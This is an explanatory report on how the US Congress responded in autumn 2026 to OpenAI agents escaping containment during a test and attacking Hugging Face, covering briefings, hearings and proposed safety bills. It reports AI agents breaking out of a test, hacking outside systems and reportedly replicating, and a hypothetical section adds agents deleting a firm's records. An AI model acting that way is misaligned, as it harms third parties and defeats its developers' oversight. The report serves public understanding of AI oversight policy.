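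As Curi pointed out, Congress had held many hearings, roundtables and briefings on AI, and members had introduced many bills. But Congress had not passed any law requiring a company like OpenAI to keep its agents contained during a test. Some journalists blamed Congress for the lack of rules. Common Dreams quoted one of them, Eric Michael Garcia, Washington bureau chief of The Independent, who mistakenly complained of "almost zero hearings" on how AI threatens national security, privacy and jobs.

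President Trump became more dismissive as the warnings grew. Asked about the hack in July, he said, "We're looking at controls," but added that he did not want to restrict the companies. When a reporter asked in September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate. He said he supported guardrails but thought companies should be responsible for policing safety. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence".

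### The closed briefing of September 16

Sanders sent his fellow senators a "Dear Colleague" letter inviting them to a session with "some of the leading experts in the world" from 4 to 5 p.m. on September 16. He cited Coxon's post and wrote, "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue."

The experts were Geoffrey Hinton, whom Sanders had interviewed at Georgetown the year before; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Sanders had quoted Hinton's odds of human extinction in his data-center bill. Tegmark had called the OpenAI incident a "canary in the coal mine". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development*, Cotra had argued in 2022 that unchecked development would probably lead to a "full-blown AI takeover", and in 2023 she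 gave roughly even odds that AI would be making most important economic and social decisions by around 2040.

Stan noted that the program included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. It also had no skeptic like Andrew Ng, who had argued against the extinction scenario at Schumer's closed forum in 2023. Cotra could tell senators what had happened at Hugging Face, but they would have to ask someone else why OpenAI had missed it or whether other computer scientists thought the danger was overstated.

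#### Who came and what they said afterwards

John Kennedy was the only Republican senator at the briefing, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, which relied on NBC News. The article does not list the Democrats who attended, though it reports what Elizabeth Warren said afterwards. Members of the House also attended.

Reporters asked Hinton how long lawmakers had to put safeguards in place. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he said. He said researchers used to expect superintelligence in 30 or 50 years, then in 10 or 20, and that many now expected it in a few. AI was already "designing better AI", he said, and the process would get out of control unless people slowed it down. He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl".

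Press accounts differ on when Hinton gave this warning and what he expected within a year. HuffPost Greece reports that he spoke of a year to journalists after the briefing, while NDTV Profit reports that he gave the warning during it. Cumhuriyet's Turkish report, *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, runs his answers together, so a reader could think he expected superintelligence within about a year. All three drew on NBC. Hinton most likely expected superintelligence in a few years and thought Congress had to act well before then. He may have been allowing for the time it takes to write and enforce a law, but he doesn't explain in the quoted remarks how he arrived at one year.

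Warren told reporters that only the last few minutes remained to gain real control over AI agents, which she said were starting to replicate. Kennedy said the danger was that AI would improve itself until it stopped being a tool and became an independent species. That is close to Hinton's view, and it is striking from a conservative Republican because his party's president had called such fears a hoax two days earlier. Sanders saw growing urgency among members of Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the hack was like science fiction that had really happened.

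#### What they did next

Kennedy asked the Senate that same day for unanimous consent to pass his bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Rand Paul blocked it by objecting, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) had reported Kennedy's plan the day before, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, so the idea can't have come from the briefing. Hinton told CNN that week that a kill switch would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

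The other attendees had also begun to act before the briefing. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence on September 23, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but Sanders had already announced the plan. Lieu had signed the House members' September 15 letter, which asked their leaders to act on "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". The House began its election recess a day early that week, after Johnson canceled Thursday's votes. Senators were also negotiating before the briefing. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week.

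The briefing may still have made some senators more determined, or persuaded an undecided Democrat, but nobody outside the room can tell. HuffPost Greece notes that there were no minutes and no sworn testimony. The public therefore doesn't know what Tegmark and Cotra told the senators, whether Cotra added anything to METR's published findings, whether anyone questioned Hinton's deadline, or what Kennedy asked. Journalists could report only what participants chose to tell them, and the people most alarmed by a briefing have the most reason to talk about it.

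### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

On September 15, the day before the briefing, Sanders made his case in public to nearly 300 people in a Washington ballroom at the Future of Life Institute's all-day "Pro-Human Assembly". Other speakers and guests included religious leaders, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. In March the institute had published 33 principles for what it calls the pro-human movement, including that people must remain in charge of AI.

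Sanders warned that AI might surpass human intelligence and escape human control. He criticized Trump but also said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, spoke next and called AI the defining issue of the time. He said tech leaders had money and power but not the public's trust.

Sanders and Bannon, who shared the stage, agreed more about who should not run the AI industry than about what its products might do. "We're not doomers," Bannon said. "But we aren't gonna give these guys carte blanche." He mainly objected to the companies' arrogance and the threat from China, and a person could share those concerns without thinking AI might escape human control. Sanders had also started from distrust of billionaires.

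Their remedies conflicted. Sanders hoped that Trump and President Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI when they met the following week. Bannon wanted to limit the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China, and said American labs should send their Chinese employees home. A treaty would probably require each government to share enough information for the other to check that it had stopped, and Bannon's restrictions would make that harder. The two men might have agreed on chips, since Sanders's data-center bill would also restrict exports of AI hardware. Neither plan appealed much to Johnson, who argued that a moratorium would put every American at risk by letting China win.

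### Hawley's investigation and the "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley had opened an investigation about a week before the briefing. It covered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and wider allegations about the risks of AI, according to FedScoop. On September 30 he held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" in the Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs, which normally deals with disaster management. Andy Kim of New Jersey was its senior Democrat. Rand Paul, who had blocked Kennedy's request two weeks earlier, chaired the full committee, so he would decide whether it marked up any bill that came out of the hearing.

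#### Painter and Kokotajlo

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that AI agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days. He warned that agents work so fast and do so much that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Painter urged companies and the government to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work, and when agents misbehave (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

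His account of supervision helps explain how 700 agents could join an attack before anyone at OpenAI noticed. It also raises a problem for any law that simply requires "human oversight". If nobody can read the agents' activity as fast as it happens, a company could comply by having someone watch a dashboard that another AI system fills in. Lawmakers would need to specify how reliable the monitoring had to be, which would require the data Painter was asking companies to publish.

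Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, was more worried about what came next. In his spoken statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate AI research itself. He said AI systems already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and he guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that AI would handle the whole research process by the end of 2028.

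Kokotajlo compared people today to managers whose employees are AI systems. After automation, he argued, they would be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would depend on the AI's explanations to understand what was happening. He expected groups of hundreds of thousands of agents, hundreds of times larger than the group that attacked Hugging Face. The 50 percent figure is a personal guess, as he told the senators, and he has resigned from one of the companies he was criticizing. But his argument about oversight doesn't depend on the date, and Painter described an early version of the same problem.

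#### Liability

Hawley repeatedly raised liability. He said that when a faulty product hurts someone, its makers "have to pay for it". He argued that every other manufacturer must follow this rule and that a failure like the July breakout would lead to recalls or lawsuits in other industries. He disagreed with much of his party and the White House, which generally preferred voluntary commitments.

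The Hugging Face attack is an awkward example for him. Manufacturers usually face product liability for things they have sold or otherwise distributed. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so its lawyers could argue that it had not put any product on the market. Hugging Face might do better suing OpenAI for running the test carelessly, or using Hawley and Chris Murphy's proposed right to sue over hacking by AI agents. The attack also gives reason to doubt that rules for finished products are enough, because it happened before release.

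Hawley's proposal could also conflict with Painter's. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep quiet about an incident unless the law requires it to report, but victims need that information to sue. Hugging Face knew somebody had attacked it before OpenAI had identified its own agents, and a smaller victim might never find out. A duty to report incidents would make the lawsuits Hawley proposed easier to bring. Several senators at the hearing supported Painter's call for more public reporting.

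#### Kim and Blumenthal

Kim said voluntary measures would not protect critical infrastructure and urged Congress to move faster on controls for AI. Richard Blumenthal attacked a safety pledge that Trump and six technology companies had signed the day before. The White House called the pledge "morally binding", but Blumenthal said it was unenforceable because the companies could decide to stop being morally bound.

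He had made a similar complaint about the voluntary commitments of July 2023, and the companies later made other promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Meta made similar statements in 2025, according to Sanders's office, which said none of the three had done anything meaningful to back them up. Companies may keep a promise without a law, but outsiders can't easily tell when a company has reached the point where it promised to stop. An enforceable rule would have to define that point.

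At the hearing, Hawley wanted companies to face strict liability, Painter wanted disclosure, and Kim wanted binding controls. One bill could include all three, but nobody proposed a plan that the others accepted, and the senators did not agree on next steps before the hearing ended.

### What each session left on the record

| | Briefing, September 16 | Hearing, September 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Sanders, by letter to colleagues | Hawley, as subcommittee chair |
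| Speakers | Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra | Witnesses including Painter and Kokotajlo |
| What the public can check | Remarks to reporters afterwards | A video recording and written testimony |
| Dated warning | "Maybe a year" to set safeguards (Hinton) | About a 50 percent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| Senators' positions | Short comments from Sanders, Warren and Kennedy | Questions and statements from Hawley, Kim, Blumenthal and others |

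Kokotajlo's exact words are on record, so at the end of 2028 anyone will be able to compare his forecast with what has happened. Hinton's warning is harder to check because news outlets already disagree about where he gave it and which event he was putting a date on. A senator who wants to cite METR's work on the Hugging Face investigation in a debate over a bill can quote Painter's testimony, but not anything Cotra said in the briefing.

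The closed format may have let senators ask basic questions they would have avoided on camera, and let Republicans listen to Hinton without seeming to contradict the president. But Kennedy was the only Republican who took that opportunity, and he then repeated the warning to reporters and on the Senate floor. Hawley criticized the industry in an open hearing. Most guests at Schumer's closed doomsday forum in 2023 submitted written statements, so the public has a fuller record of it than of the closed session Sanders held three years later.

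## The Senate safety bills of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader from South Dakota, tried to write a bill requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to guard against catastrophes. By September 29 their talks had stalled. Other senators offered bills for an AI safety board, an emergency shutdown switch, criminal liability for hacking by AI agents and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Two of these senators asked the Senate to pass their bills immediately, but a single Republican's objection blocked each request.

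### What Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were drafting

Most of what the public knows about the draft comes from anonymous sources. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, carried a Reuters report on September 11 that relied on Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another source familiar with them. The senators were still negotiating every part of the draft.

Two aides said the bill would create a "duty of care" for developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. One aide said companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The bill would cover only the most advanced models, such as those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

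Courts already apply a duty of care in negligence cases. According to *Panel* (2026), Keith's account of a discussion among legal and technology experts, a person who sues generally has to show that the defendant had such a duty, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a legally recognized injury. A suit therefore has to wait until someone is hurt, and the negotiators wanted the government to be able to act earlier. CNA reported on September 14 that a Senate aide and a lobbyist had told Reuters the commerce secretary could ask a developer for evidence that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.

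Reuters could not determine what would qualify as "reasonable", and the strength of the bill depends on that word. If auditors found that a model gives a terrorist useful advice, the company might reply that its safeguards are as good as its competitors'. The company would pass if "reasonable" meant normal for the industry, but might fail if it meant the best protection anyone knew how to build. The auditors would presumably come from CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing center.

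The negotiators were also "aiming" to let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, according to one of the aides and the source familiar with the talks. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. How much power the government would have was still under discussion. If officials could block a release without going to court, the developer would lose sales while it waited for a judge, but if they had to persuade a judge first, it might release the model before the ruling.

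Two aides said the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. One gave the example of someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon. This preemption would be much narrower than the moratorium Cruz proposed in 2025, which covered most state laws regulating AI, but it would cover the dangers that most worry supporters of frontier regulation.

The negotiators said less on the record, and they described the bill somewhat differently. Cruz posted on X that it would "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar spoke of "the greatest risks posed by AI models" and wanted developers to work with government experts who would verify and test their models. The July attack on Hugging Face fits her description but not his, since nobody misused the agents and no weapon was involved. Thune told reporters on September 14 that Congress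 could put guardrails around the more consequential threats without harming the country's position in the AI race, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a fuller version of the Reuters story.

### From momentum to standstill

On September 10 the senators seemed about a week from introducing a bill. The next day Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that they disagreed over how far the bill should go, though she still considered it the most likely route to action that year.

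The AI companies were divided too. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. The bill has government auditors, but in the aides' account the commerce secretary would have the power to demand evidence and run tests, with no mention of a duty to do either. A secretary serving a president who dislikes AI regulation might never use the power, leaving the companies to judge their own precautions.

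Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were close on some issues. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June that OpenAI wanted Congress to build on existing state measures, an approach it called "reverse federalism". The measures included a relatively strong Illinois law that Anthropic also supported. Altman was then visiting members of both parties to promote a plan that included mandatory review of models.

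By September 16 the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks later Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," he said, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

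That explains the delay but not the disagreement. Cruz was more specific on the Senate floor later that day, when he explained why he was blocking a Democratic bill. His reasons are the best public evidence of what he would not give up in his own talks. In November he still hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk, and in early December lawmakers had not settled the question of state law.

### Kennedy's switch and Warner's board

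John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act was the first bill to fail by unanimous consent, on September 16. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it, Anews reported. Kennedy argued that people must be able to shut down a model that improves itself beyond their control.

Rand Paul thought Congress should understand the technology before it imposed such a broad requirement. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Kennedy had described a bill about advanced models, so a simple prescribing program would probably be exempt. But if hospitals run their tools on an advanced model, shutting it down would disable them too, and someone would have to plan for that. Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent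 AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy turned him down, arguing that another study could cause more delay.

A switch also helps only if the company knows something is wrong. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

Mark Warner made a more ambitious proposal on September 29, when he asked for unanimous consent to pass a new bill that did not yet have a number. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

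Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible". His co-sponsor Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, argued for compulsory standards by pointing to the companies' plans to go public. He asked whether firms "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would really restrain themselves when they could maximize the value of the sale. His argument doesn't depend on executives being dishonest, since one who sincerely wants to delay a risky model may still face investors who want it on the market.

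Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that federal standards had to address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". If the aides described his draft correctly, it would also give the commerce secretary a good deal of authority. The two proposals therefore differed mainly on who would make the final decision about blocking a model and what would happen to state law.

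Cruz added that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". Passing an unnumbered bill without debate would have been hasty. Warner can hardly have expected to succeed, and more likely wanted to make a Republican object in public. But Cruz's own negotiations were closed, and voters knew what was discussed mainly through unnamed aides.

Maria Cantwell, who had commented on Cruz's draft as the senior Democrat on his committee, published her own framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks on October 7, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026). The framework included a role for federal testing but no legal text.

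### Hawley's two bills

Josh Hawley worked on two bills, each with a different Democrat. In September, he and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, their 2025 bill to have the Energy Department test the largest models. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in the letter, which Solender obtained. They had good reason to bypass the Commerce Committee, since the bill had been sitting there for a year and the committee's chairman was negotiating his own bill.

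The bill would let Congress collect evidence about dangerous abilities before choosing permanent rules, but a developer whose model did badly in the tests could apparently still release it. Hawley again called for mandatory testing before deployment in a Washington Post op-ed on September 29, citing national security.

Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. The bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to people who use AI agents and companies that build them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason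 to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an actual or attempted offense. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to "develop responsibly or face prison time".

Hawley's case for this bill does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence, so a senator who thinks the talk of extinction is nonsense can still vote for it to punish hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that he said at his September 30 hearing that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He objected ("No, no, no") to company leaders who described their products as out of control and then asked for a part in writing the rules and an antitrust exemption that would let them cooperate with one another.

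The bill should also make it less important that OpenAI had not yet put its agents on the market when they attacked Hugging Face, because a hacking law concerns what someone does to another person's computer.

Criminal liability is harder to justify when no human intended the crime. Experts on the panel Keith covered warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law, though they noted that some statutes require only recklessness. They also saw difficulties where several parties had modified an open-source model. A developer that carefully tests its model for hacking ability also creates proof that it knew about that ability. Hawley and Murphy partly dealt with this through the words "had reason to know", since a company could not escape liability by refusing to test its model. But courts would have to decide how much a company should have known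 about a new model.

Victims and prosecutors must also work out whose agents did it. In May 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a software registry. Independent researchers later blamed a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained the letters "oai", according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating. The law firm also found that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms made business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms would not protect a developer from prosecution, but they might shift the cost of a civil judgment onto a customer that had no say in how the developer trained the agent.

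The panel discussed covering harms too large for a company to pay for with mandatory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on compensation for nuclear accidents.

### A permanent ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed banning the most capable systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their bill, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. One covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

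Their press release, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A model that equals people at programming, mathematics, translation and legal research, but not at most other work, might be illegal under the first wording but legal under this one. Read strictly, the first wording might ban systems that companies already sell.

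S. 2938 uses a similar phrase in its definition but adds other conditions, and a finding that a model is superintelligent would lead only to study and advice. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, officials would supervise the system's destruction. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty". TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had become unacceptable. Vagueness that is tolerable in a research program is a problem in a criminal law, because engineers need to know whether they are breaking it.

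The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had clear rules and a way to review models. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Associated Press. The department would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. Casar said the bill would immediately halt work on some other abilities, including developing new AI in place of people.

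The new pause is better aimed than the one in Sanders's March data-center bill, because it would apply to development itself and end when the regulator was ready. However, the president normally chooses who runs a cabinet department, so a president who wanted to end the pause could appoint a secretary who would quickly write weak rules.

If people permanently lost control of a system, they could not recall it, sue its developer or correct the law afterwards, so only a rule that works in advance would help. That is the best reason for a ban, and some people in the industry accept it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because he thought superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. A few endorsements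 can't show how many of their colleagues agree, but they come from people who build the systems.

Someone can accept the danger and still oppose the ban. An American ban would not stop a Chinese laboratory. The sponsors would commit the government to seeking international agreements and using export controls, but American companies would have to stop before those efforts had worked. The ban is also permanent, so if researchers showed how to keep such a system safe, Congress would have to repeal or amend the law before anyone could build it. OpenAI has described a different approach, in which developers would gradually raise the limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improved. That would work only if someone could tell when the techniques were good enough.

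With little chance of passage in 2026, Sanders said he would revive the bill when the new Congress met in January.

### How the main proposals differ

| Proposal | Who is covered | What triggers action | Who decides | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft, as aides and a lobbyist described it | Developers of the most advanced models | A request for evidence, an audit, or a release the government thinks unsafe | Commerce secretary, with a role for federal courts | States could not enforce laws on certain AI risks |
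| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Frontier developers | A planned release or a safety incident | New board in the Commerce Department | Too little preemption to satisfy Cruz |
| S. 2938 | Developers using more than 10^26 operations | A request from the Energy Department, or release without taking part | Energy Department tests; Congress chooses permanent rules | No preemption in the testing program |
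| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking, or an attempt at it | Prosecutors, attorneys general and courts | State attorneys general could sue to stop an offense |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or organization | Advanced development during the pause; superintelligence at any time | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | No preemption in the sponsors' summary |

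### One model under three of them

Suppose a company finishes training a frontier model in early 2027 and plans to release it on June 1. In March, agents running on the model escape from an internal hacking test, break into a software firm and delete its customer records. The company's testers also find that the model can guide a novice through several difficult steps in making a pathogen.

Under the Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft, the pathogen matters most. The commerce secretary asks the company for evidence that it has taken reasonable precautions, and the company sends a description of the filters it has added. Auditors test the model, get past the filters and advise against release. The government tries to block the release, the company goes to court, and a judge who may never have seen a safety test must decide whether the filters were a reasonable precaution. The break-in might not count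 by itself, because a firm's lost records fall well short of a catastrophe, though the auditors could cite it as a sign of poor containment. If the secretary never asks for evidence, the release goes ahead. A state with a stricter law on AI and biological weapons could no longer enforce it.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, by contrast, covers the hacking but not the pathogen advice. The company was running a hacking test, so it plainly knew what its agents could do, and the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. Prosecutors could charge the company even though the model was not yet on sale, and an attorney general could sue to stop further attacks. But unless a judge ordered otherwise, the company could still release the model on June 1 while the case went on, with the model still able to give the pathogen advice.

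The Sanders-Casar bill would have affected the company before any of this happened. During the pause, the company could not have developed the model if it was advanced enough to be covered. If the new department had already written its rules, officials would have monitored the training and supervised the removal of the model's ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks. The company would have needed approval for June 1. Officials would then have faced the harder question of whether the model matched people across a broad range of tasks. If they decided it did, the department would have supervised its destruction, whether or not the filters worked, and the developers might have faced prison.

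### What stood in the way

The calendar was the most obvious obstacle. When Reuters reported on the talks on September 11, the House had one week of session left before the November 3 election and the Senate had three, which ruled out most contested bills. But the calendar does not explain why an AI bill could not pass after the election, as the energy permitting package did. The AI negotiators lacked the agreed text and presidential support that the permitting package had.

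Schatz thought the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election, and otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session. Warner was more fatalistic. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," he said, according to the Associated Press. As Solender pointed out, Congress has often worked across party lines after a crisis. The attack on Hugging Face was evidently not serious enough to make it do so.

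Speaker Mike Johnson, who could keep a Senate bill off the House floor, gave no sign in September that he wanted one. After a White House lunch with technology executives on September 29, he promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate, but he did not commit to any legislation. He had largely deferred to Trump on AI, and in June he had said he would coordinate any House work on it with the president. His refusal to commit was mostly a consequence of Trump's stance, and he would probably have changed his position if Trump had changed his.

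Trump said on September 14 that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters took this to suggest that he would not sign new rules. Asked two weeks later why the industry's leaders should regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." In June, however, he had signed an order suggesting that companies give the government 30 days to review their latest models before release. A bill that made this review compulsory would build on that order, though it would go further than he wanted.

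The same is true of the accord that he and the executives signed on September 29, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and lists specific steps. It was voluntary, and Blumenthal had good reason to call it unenforceable. It immediately gave Republicans a reason to wait. When Johnson had the chance to describe the legislation he would like, he praised the accord's internal controls and layers of review.

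But the signatories also accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A senator could copy the steps into a bill, and companies that had promised to follow them would find it awkward to call them impossible. Thom Tillis made a similar suggestion, that the industry work out what rules it could operate within and perhaps use a form of certification. The drawback of starting from the companies' list is that they had little reason to agree to anything that would stop a release.

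Preemption was the obstacle senators could do most about, since they could trade it for something. Cruz would not accept national standards without it. Many Democrats had decided by June that they would rather wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the final bill. Giving up state laws for a weak federal duty would have been a poor trade for them. If Congress copied the stricter state rules into federal law, as OpenAI's "reverse federalism" might allow, Democrats would lose less by agreeing to preemption, but Trump would have more reason to veto the bill. A bill light enough for him to sign would struggle to win the Democratic votes Thune needed to reach 60.

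## After the November 2026 election

On November 3, 2026, voters gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Lau and colleagues put the result at 56 seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills reach the floor. But they will need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto what they pass. By early December they hadn't settled who should write a frontier AI law, and the leading House bill had no final text. The AI measures most likely to pass before January were limits on chip exports to China.

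### What the polls measured

In an exit poll, 56 percent of respondents called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, Crowell & Moring reported. This appears to be the NBC poll that Lau and colleagues cite. The figure combines two subjects, so it doesn't show how many respondents feared losing control of AI and how many didn't want a noisy data center next door.

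Voters also decided about 45 local ballot measures on data centers, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Crowell & Moring put the number that passed at more than 40. The measures are weak evidence of concern about frontier models, since Landes found that the campaigns were mostly about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

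A slightly more relevant AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", the Associated Press reported. People who want a pause think so, but so might a parent worried about chatbots or an accountant worried about work. Neither figure shows how many people want the government to test models before release, let alone ban superintelligence.

Opposition to data centers and concern about frontier AI can go together. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to data centers and also called for a pause in AI development. But a senator could address much of the public's unease with a bill on electricity prices, without mentioning frontier models. As introduced, the energy permitting package that cleared Congress on December 1 included protections for ratepayers against the costs of data centers.

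### A new committee or the old ones

John Hickenlooper's November request for a select committee on AI was at least the third from a Senate Democrat that autumn. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had asked for one on September 9 and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico on September 24 (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". His committee would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate work across the Senate. He did not propose a membership or a detailed jurisdiction.

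Hickenlooper had withheld his endorsement in the leadership race, which gave him a little leverage. WFTV reported that he wanted the next leader to have a "day one plan for responsible regulation". Chris Van Hollen, the Maryland Democrat challenging Chuck Schumer, replied on November 22 with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the existing committees would keep working on near-term bills while the joint committee developed proposals that fell under more than one committee. Van Hollen also wanted the full Senate to take up bills faster when they had broad bipartisan support in committee. That change might help an AI bill more than a new committee would, because so many bills stall after markup.

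Like Cruz, some Democrats who were about to lead Senate committees objected, worried that another panel would complicate work they had already begun. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the incoming Finance chair, said he would "want to see the specifics". Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, did not immediately endorse the idea either. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions, though Hakeem Jeffries, the New York Democrat in line to become speaker, had declined in October to rule one out.

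The new committee's influence would depend largely on whether it could approve bills. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can send legislation to the floor, while its Special Committee on Aging can only study and recommend. Luján's description is closer to the Aging Committee, which would take little power from the existing chairs but would let them ignore its advice. A committee with the Intelligence Committee's powers could write one bill covering testing, liability and chips, but the existing chairs would have good reason to oppose such a committee.

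A House draft shows why someone might want a single AI committee. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page draft in June but split it up because it would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The Senate's record gives reason to doubt that a new committee would help. In September, Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* noted that earlier working groups and new committees on AI had not advanced bills beyond basic proposals and road maps. Schumer's forums ended the same way. A new panel would also need months to hire staff, and it would not change any senator's view of state law.

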